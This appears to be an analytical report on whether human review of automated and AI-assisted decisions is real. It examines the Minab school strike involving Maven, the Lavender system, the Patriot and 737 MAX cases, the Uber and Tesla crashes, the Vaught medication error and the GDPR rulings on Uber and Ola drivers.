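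In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* identifies the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

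Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and again in October. By mid-October the report had not appeared. Advisers to Hegseth had told some Pentagon staff that it would not come out before the elections, although nobody had made a final decision on the date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The bill would achieve little if the Pentagon kept saying, as it did in October, that the investigation was ongoing.

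### Human error or AI error

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists over many years. Reviewers would normally have checked the list again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and flagged anything odd, so that software could compare old and new images. Reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason to flag the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought a common human error was more likely than a failure of new technology.

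This explanation is right that people let the wrong label stand, but it attributes the error to thousands of people over about ten years, which is an extreme case of the problem of many hands. Albergotti's sources also put much of the blame on analysts for missing the changes, but Bloomberg later reported that one analyst had seen them in 2019 and written a note. That analyst did the job properly. The failure was that nobody had set up a way for the note to reach the people choosing targets.

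The competing explanation, that AI made the error, spread in the first days after the strike. Much of the suspicion fell on Claude, a language model from Anthropic that summarises documents within Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets. Maven passed along a label that was already wrong, and no public evidence shows that any model misread an image of the school or invented a fact about it.

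AI may still have contributed, since the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on it among the causes. Centcom's staff may have taken the absence of a warning in Maven as a sign that nothing was wrong, like the students in Skitka's flight experiment who missed events that their automated aid failed to report.

### Baker's argument

Kevin Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, argues that institutions chose to work at a speed that left no time for judgement, and he rejects the other two explanations. "Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps between detecting something and destroying it. Baker also argues that the debate about Claude distracted people from the decision to shorten those steps.

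Before Maven, officers worked across eight or nine separate systems and compared the results by hand. Maven put everything on one screen, where three clicks turn a point on a map into a formal detection. Baker thinks the slow work served a purpose the military never acknowledged. An organisation that runs on formal rules needs people who notice when a case doesn't fit them. It can't easily admit this, because its decisions would then look like matters of opinion. So people exercise this judgement in meetings, cross-checks and delays, which look like waste to anyone trying to speed things up. Reformers remove them but keep the written procedure. The next target package looks complete, and nobody is prompted to ask whether the building is still a military base.

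On this view, calling the strike an "AI problem" gives the people who chose the speed "a place to hide". This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, since the software would be blamed instead of people.

Baker's best historical evidence is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. General Wesley Clark had demanded 2,000 targets for the Kosovo air war. CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav government supply office and tried to locate it using three outdated maps. The aircraft hit the embassy, 440 metres from the office, and killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not include the new location. Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer whose book Baker relies on, found that each review of the target had depended on the previous one, so a single mistake looked as if several people had confirmed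 it. On the night of the strike, an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts, but when asked specifically about collateral damage, he could not put a concern into words.

The case closely resembles Minab. It supports Baker's claim that a demand for large numbers of targets makes people less inclined to question any one of them. But it also shows that an organisation can make this mistake without Maven, so shortening the process with software can't be a necessary cause. In both cases, nobody had kept the database up to date. George Tenet, who ran the CIA in 1999, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

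Baker wrote in March, before the reports about ignored warnings. Those reports support the claim that somebody chose speed, but they fit less well with the idea that the system ran so smoothly that nobody could have noticed a problem. If CNN's sources are right, commanders decided to go ahead despite warnings, which puts more of the responsibility on particular people and less on the design of the software.

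### Checking the 3.6 seconds

Baker cites Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Maven. Twenty soldiers handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

If 20 people share 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person makes 50 an hour and has 72 seconds for each. This assumes that each decision needs only one person. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target.

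But this was a goal for exercises, not a rate measured in the Minab strike. Baker blurs the difference when he writes that nobody was going to search for the school online "at a thousand decisions an hour". The first day's bombing averaged about 42 targets an hour, or one every 86 seconds, which is 24 times slower than the goal. At that pace, twenty people sharing the reviews equally would have had almost 29 minutes per target. This calculation uses the pace of the bombing, but reviewers could have spread their work over the preceding days. No published account gives the number of reviewers or when they started.

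The pace also fell after the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the United States had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or roughly 400 a day after the first day's 1,000.

If one person needed ten minutes to compare a recent satellite image with an old one and search for the site on the internet, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 14 people could do in a single 12-hour shift. If a proper check took an hour, 12 people could do it in a week of 12-hour days. According to The New York Times, the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military commands. These analysts had other work, and some targets would have needed far more than an hour. Still, the shortage of time looks much smaller than at the insurer, where six reviewers had enough work for 124. If so, the military could have found the people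 for a basic check without giving up the first day's targets.

### Which checks did the tempo remove?

Giving the final approver more time might not have changed the outcome. The package labeled the building as military, and rereading it would have shown the same wrong label. Extra time would have helped only if the approver had used it to consult something outside the package, or had sent the target back to someone who could. Likewise, more time with the insurer's file would not have supplied the missing document.

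The effect of speed is easier to see in the earlier checks.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Part played by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the database up to date | The label stayed wrong for about ten years | Little, since other countries and weapons had priority |
| Passing on the 2019 note | It stayed in an unconnected system | None that anyone has reported |
| Rechecking records with a warning | Commanders went ahead without it | Direct, according to two of CNN's sources |
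| Rechecking fixed sites before the war | Analysts started with mobile and more threatening targets | Direct, since they had not finished when the strikes began |
| Preparing the target list by hand | Hours of work shrank to minutes | Clear, but the slower work might not have exposed the error |
| Civilian-harm review | Nobody on the team saw the site | Uncertain, since staff cuts and a decision to exclude the team explain most of it |

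The two rechecks are therefore the strongest evidence that haste mattered, because in both, someone would have looked at newer information, which showed a school. Just Security, a forum for legal analysis, likewise focuses on officers who reportedly created the coordinates from old data without checking it against current images.

The warnings may have been less useful than they sound, because much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old and hundreds of records could have carried the same alert. Ben's colleagues had stopped reading a similar warning, the red banner on 400 of his files. But Ben could only put one file on hold at a time, while a senior commander could have ordered analysts to recheck all the old records, or postponed strikes on the fixed sites among them. If the reports are accurate, the commanders met three conditions for blame that the claims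 reviewer only partly meets, because they had the knowledge, the control and an alternative. They were also acting under a president's demand for a large attack, and nobody has published what they told him about the risk.

An investigator could test how much review time mattered by giving the original target package, mixed in with others, to officers who know nothing about Minab. The name and location would be disguised in a way that still let the officers look up current images. One group would have two minutes per target and another would have an hour. A third group would have an hour but could use only the package. If only the officers with both an hour and outside access found the school, then neither more time nor outside access would be enough on its own.

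### Twenty seconds with Lavender

The reported problem in Gaza was much closer to the insurer's. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine and Local Call a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had few or no women in their military wings.

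The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been on the list by mistake. Listening for a woman's voice would catch some of these errors, but it could not show that the software had misclassified a male police officer or aid worker as a fighter.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law. The two accounts contradict each other about what the analysts did. The officers' testimony is anonymous, and outsiders have no logs to compare with it.

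Even if the officer's description is accurate, a shortage of time may not explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each target. Sixty targets at that rate take 20 minutes. He may have had a lot of other work, or his superiors may have wanted results faster than he could check them. But he may also have stopped after 20 seconds because nobody required more, in which case more time alone would not have improved his review.

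### A minute to decide on a Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. Cummings's account of operators who had ten seconds to veto the computer draws on this case. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the crew had longer, about one minute, for the whole decision on whether to fire.

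The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They fired in self-defence. According to the board, the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the crew lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft nearby because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

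In the Tornado case, a delay would probably have prevented the deaths. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would have led the system to reclassify it. The crew would have seen the change on screen without having to search for it. At Minab, the label would have stayed the same however long the approver waited.

The crew also had a reason to hurry that Centcom's planners lacked, since a real missile would have killed them while they waited. How much weight that fear deserved depends on how common real missiles were. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft,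 and it recommended giving operators more control. That required changes to the software, displays and training, because an operator who sees only a threatening symbol can't use extra control well.

### Slower shifts in the invasion of Iraq

The nearest thing to a comparison of fast and slow review by people doing the same job is Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of urgent targeting in the same war, which Baker summarises. British officers led some shifts in the air operations centre and American officers led others. The Americans pressed ahead, while the British went back over the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe credited the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities" with calming a sometimes chaotic pace. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

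Baker concludes that mistakes were caught because of the delay. That is possible, but the British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, and a rule that forbids a risky strike prevents the harm even if the officer applies it in two seconds. The British may also have approved fewer strikes, so a fair comparison would need to count incidents per strike. Nobody assigned the shifts at random, so they could also have differed in time of day or type of target.

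The absence of incidents may also be partly luck. If every shift had a one in 20 chance of a serious incident, regardless of who was in charge, a run of 20 shifts would pass without one about 36% of the time. Baker doesn't give the number of shifts, the number of incidents under American leadership, or the number of legitimate targets that escaped while the British were deliberating. The comparison is a good reason to run a proper trial in exercises, with the same rules and targets for both groups but different amounts of review time.

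### The military case for speed

Military planners have better reasons to value speed than an insurer that wants to process more claims. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a review that ends after the launch is too late to protect anyone. Before the war with Iran, Pentagon officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If that shortened the war or prevented missile attacks on cities, a faster process could have saved civilians as well as soldiers. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who set up Project Maven in 2017, wanted the United States to make decisions faster than China and Russia because the American advantage in precision weapons was shrinking.

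Automation can also give people more time to think. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said that thousands of analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks, such as watching drone footage. Software that took over those tasks could have freed them to compare old records with new images. Software could also make the comparison itself, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the school. Commanders decide whether an army uses the saved hours for checking. Woods's law of stretched systems predicts that they will ask for more targets, as the officers did in the Gulf War review he quotes.

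The argument that targets may vanish during a longer review applies poorly to Minab, because a building stays where it is. The analysts sensibly rechecked mobile targets first, because those records go out of date fastest. But planners could have left any fixed site with an old record off the first day's list until someone had looked at a current image. They might reply that the people and equipment inside would leave as soon as the bombing began, and that surprise works only once, but that is a reason to check fixed sites before the war starts. The United States and Israel attacked first, so the analysts missed a deadline that their own side had set.

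## Accident investigations in transport and hospitals

The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, but American transport investigators routinely publish theirs, sometimes with timings to the hundredth of a second. Their reports, along with a federal inspection of a Tennessee hospital, let readers compare what investigators found with whom the law held responsible. One case, the Uber crash in Tempe, is a hard test for the argument about shortened review time because the operator was looking away from the road while she still had time to act.

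### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months. A Lion Air flight fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later for as long as the false reading lasted. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

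The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined how Boeing had judged this danger in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and take "immediate action", an assumption allowed by guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Boeing therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", and the grade determined how strict the safety requirements were. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so Boeing was in effect relying on pilots to react quickly instead of on a second sensor. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020), using a single sensor broke with engineering tradition and an FAA requirement.

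The NTSB report does not define "immediate" in seconds. The figure usually cited from federal guidance is four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about the result.

Boeing's later simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. The testers moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement, so the test pilots did not face the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures came first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

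Boeing and some politicians at first drew attention to the pilots' actions. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing noted in a statement that pilots on the aircraft's previous flight had used the correct procedure, and that the Indonesian report did not state whether the pilots who died had done so. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures. The next month Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that pilots trained in the United States could have handled the situation.

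The previous Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. The captain cut the power to the stabiliser after several nose-down movements, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power for good. But he hadn't acted immediately either, and Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit had helped by working out what to do. According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. All three were trained, so it makes sense to question Boeing's assumption before blaming the crews.

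The pilots may also have made mistakes. The FAA had sent out instructions for this fault after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser as instructed, but flight data suggest that someone restored it about half a minute before impact. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB, which had also criticised Boeing's assumptions, objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance. In the NTSB's view, the crew had mismanaged the stabiliser controls and the engine thrust.

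The pilots' time limit came from the aircraft's design, not from a manager's quota, and most pilots could not have known about it because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The people who built the aircraft were under the more familiar pressure to work quickly. Business Jet Traveler lists production pressures and faulty assumptions about pilots' response times among the explanations in the House report, which Democratic staff wrote. In its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee also blamed a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

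Prosecutors blamed a much smaller group. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. In the agreement, prosecutors attributed the deception to two technical pilots and said that senior management had not facilitated it. They tried one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, but no executives. Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

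### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez.

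| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
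| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as she takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Every time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking at false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

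An alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late to help a driver, but Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without one. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. By the NTSB's figures, a driver who braked hard within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. A simple calculation gives the driver slightly more time. At the braking force police thought possible on that road, the car needed about 73 feet to stop, which left 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds, for the driver to react.

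Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, or almost 11 minutes. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it. Lauren Smiley reported in Wired in 2022 that, according to Vasquez's lawyers, she was only listening to the show and had been looking down at messages on her work phone.

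The argument that institutions give operators too little time does not explain this failure. Nobody had told Vasquez to hurry, and watching the road was her main task. The drivers in the experiments about Robyn's crash were suddenly asked to take over, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the hazard before her car's software recognised it. Her case is closer to that of Ben, who ignored a banner he had time to read.

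#### Uber's part in the distraction

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its engineers had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

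Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. This closely matches what Woods would predict, since the company used a labour-saving tool to increase output. Fortune (2019) notes that the change came less than five months before the crash and that Uber's rival Cruise used two drivers.

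A second person or a supervisor might have told Vasquez to put her phone away. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. No one had reported Vasquez, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

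The NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", much the same inattention that Bainbridge described in people who watch reliable systems. It also called one of her glances, which lasted 26.5 seconds, a clear example of deliberate distraction. These descriptions are compatible because Uber could expect some operators to stop paying attention, just as an insurer can expect some reviewers to miss errors, but each operator still chose whether to pick up a phone. Uber's failure to supervise its operators was a system failure, but it did not involve a shortage of time.

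#### The charge against the operator

Sheila Polk, the county attorney who examined Uber's role, announced in March 2019 that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The NTSB did not adopt its report on Uber's safety culture until that November. Prosecutors in a different county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

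The prosecutors and the NTSB agreed about what Vasquez had done but differed over how much attention the company deserved, partly because they had different jobs. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and it made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and federal regulators, whereas a prosecutor has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime. A recording of someone looking at her lap is easier to match to a crime than a company's failure to watch such recordings. Elish's moral crumple zone fits only part of the outcome, because Vasquez was the only person convicted but could have kept her eyes on the road.

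### RaDonda Vaught and the medication cabinet

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered two milligrams of the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, an experienced nurse helping out in the neurological intensive care unit that day, instead gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used to breathe. Nobody was monitoring Murphey while she waited, and her heart stopped. ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors* recounts that staff revived her too late to prevent brain death.

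Vaught had taken the drug from a computerised cabinet, which normally releases only drugs a pharmacist has approved for the patient. A nurse who can't wait for approval can use an override to open the full stock. Vaught typed "VE" for Versed and found nothing, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" again and selected vecuronium.

RaDonda Vaught testified that nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the medication cabinet's safeguards every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids without doing so, Brett Kelman reported for Kaiser Health News. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, and that the hospital had told nurses to use them to get round delays while it replaced its records system. A medication safety officer at Vanderbilt testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death.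 Even if he was right, nurses would probably have kept up a habit that the hospital had encouraged.

If Vaught's account is accurate, the override would be excusable under the substitution test, because her colleagues did the same. The test is much less useful for judging what she did next. Versed comes as a liquid, whereas vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid before injecting it. The cap had a warning that the vial contained a paralysing agent. Vaught turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but did not check the name on the front. She was talking to a trainee at the time, and later told the state nursing board that she had been complacent and distracted. Reading the name takes a second or two, and she handled the vial for much longer.

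Leaving Murphey unmonitored is harder to assess. Vaught thought she had given a sedative that can slow breathing, so she had reason to stay or ask someone else to watch. But federal inspectors found that Vanderbilt's policy on giving drugs did not specify how, or how often, nurses should monitor a patient afterwards. The scanning area also lacked the barcode readers that nurses elsewhere in the hospital used to compare a drug with the doctor's order, and one would probably have caught the error without anyone having to be more careful.

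#### The inspection and the trial

Vaught admitted the error as soon as a colleague showed her the vial. The hospital told the medical examiner about the death but not about the vecuronium, and it did not report the error to state or federal officials, although it should have. It fired Vaught in January 2018 and reached a confidential settlement with the family. Tennessee's health department at first decided not to discipline her.

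Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programmes, visited the hospital from 31 October to 8 November 2018 in response to an anonymous complaint. They found that it had failed to ensure safe care and to protect patients from neglect, according to *Hospital investigated after nurse accidentally gives 75-year-old patient lethal injection drug*. CMS declared that patients were in "immediate jeopardy" and threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement, as *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* in Becker's Hospital Review reports. Losing that agreement could have cost the hospital a large part of its income.

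The threat lasted only a few weeks. CMS accepted the hospital's plan for changes on 29 November, and its *Retraction of Termination Notice* (2018) confirmed that Vanderbilt would remain in Medicare. In a statement that Nashville Medical News published in *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018), the hospital attributed the death to a staff member who had bypassed several safety mechanisms.

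Prosecutors charged Vaught in February 2019, and the nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. At her trial in March 2022, a state investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore "a heavy burden of responsibility" for the death, though the state had criminally charged only Vaught. The jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

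A University of Florida case summary (2022) argued that Vaught "was NOT reckless — she was human". The jury partly agreed. It rejected the original charge of reckless homicide, which required that she knew the risk and ignored it, and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Criminal negligence requires only that she should have known the risk and that her conduct fell far below an ordinary standard of care. The jury therefore placed her conduct between an ordinary mistake and recklessness, where just culture principles give the least guidance.

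The evidence supports a narrower claim than Vaught's supporters often make. Vanderbilt made the error easier to commit and harder to catch, faced no criminal charge, and publicly described the death as one person's doing. But Vaught also missed warnings that she had time to read, and nobody has shown that most nurses would have missed them. Researchers could test this in a simulation by asking nurses to fetch a sedative from a cabinet that returns vecuronium for "VE", while a trainee asks them questions, and counting how many fail to notice the error before the injection. If half failed, Vaught's conviction would look like punishment for bad luck. If one in 200 failed, the case against her would be stronger, but the hospital would still have a reason to change the cabinet, because a large hospital gives thousands of doses a day. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices has recommended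 that cabinets require at least five letters for an override search, and a search for "VERSE" would not have found vecuronium.

### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury in Miami could divide the fault, which the juries and prosecutors in the criminal cases could not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

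Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury set the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, far more than McGee's share of the losses. McGee had already settled with the victims.

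Like Vasquez, McGee was distracted by a phone, not a deadline, while supervising a car. He was also pressing the accelerator, which prevented the car from braking for the obstacle. But Vasquez was a trained employee whose job was to watch a test system, while McGee was a customer. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do. A driver who overestimates a system because of how the manufacturer describes it has a partial excuse. Vasquez did not have that excuse, because she had learned about her system's limits in training.

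Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the losses, that limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

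The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and misleading claims (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

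Leveson's objection that such percentages are arbitrary applies here, since no measurement could show that Tesla's share was 33% rather than 25% or 40%. Still, the jury heard evidence against the company in public. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and Vanderbilt's agreement with Murphey's family was confidential. Both institutions may have paid heavily, but the settlements led to no public finding about their conduct, while the charges against Vasquez and Vaught led to open hearings and convictions. People who follow only the criminal cases will tend to overestimate the operators' share of the legal consequences.

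### What investigations can and cannot show

Investigators with access to records can trace a failure through an organisation, which laboratory experiments cannot do. The NTSB connected a glance at a phone with a staffing decision five months earlier, unwatched recordings and a disabled braking system. It could check some of these connections using Volvo's simulations, which showed what would probably have happened with the brakes switched on. In the 737 MAX case, it found that the safety assessment had left out the alerts pilots would face, a gap that counting pilot errors would not have revealed.

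Investigators are less able to establish how unusual the operator's behaviour was, because they seldom examine trips that ended safely. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If operators looked at their phones on a third of those trips, distraction was normal and usually harmless. If they did so on one trip in 1,000, Vasquez was a rare exception. Each case would justify a different judgement of her and of Uber, but the 18 operators caught by occasional checks are too little evidence to tell which is true.

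The cameras facing Uber's operators also recorded uneventful trips, so investigators could have drawn 200 of those recordings at random and measured how long each operator looked away from the road. Comparing trips from before October 2017 with later ones would also test whether moving to one operator per car mattered. The equivalent in the Vaught case would be to sample overrides that ended with the right drug and count how many nurses had read the front of the vial. Hospitals rarely film their nurses, so someone would have to watch them work, and nurses who know they are being watched will probably read more labels.

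Some investigations contain a small comparison of this kind. The flight recorder from the Lion Air aircraft still held the data from its previous flight, so the NTSB could show that even a crew who survived had not reacted as Boeing expected. The Tempe recordings contained another comparison. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first lap of the route, Vasquez drove along the same stretch of road when nobody was crossing and looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, more than five times as long as she did just before she hit Herzberg. At the speed limit, the car would have covered a third of a mile in that time.

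## Legal tests of real review and limits on workload

Under European data protection law, a person's rights can depend on whether a human really reviewed an automated decision about them. A court may therefore have to decide whether the review was real even when nobody was physically hurt, whereas the criminal cases against Vasquez and Vaught each followed a death.

### Article 22 and the Uber and Ola drivers

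Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, a law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. People subject to such a decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. A company avoids these duties if it can show that one of its staff made the decision, so it has a reason to put a person in the process and to exaggerate what that person does.

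Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it shut down their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that a Risk team in Kraków manually investigated each case of possible fraud its software flagged. The district court accepted this in March 2021. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that the drivers had not contested Uber's account. In a judgment on Ola, a similar ride-hailing company, the same court ordered an explanation of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to one.

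The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber's reviewers on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the court said Uber had not shown that the Risk team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, and it gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court notes that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused information to three drivers but not to a fourth.

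According to WageIndicator, drivers in the Ola appeal wanted details such as their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how the company allocated rides. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three linked rulings, that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about both companies' algorithms.

The law firm BDK Advokati reads the Uber ruling to mean that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer in Kraków could have had both but only ten seconds to review each driver. The court did not measure review times, and Uber lost mainly because it had no evidence of what its reviewers did. A company with records of interviews and reversed decisions might have won.

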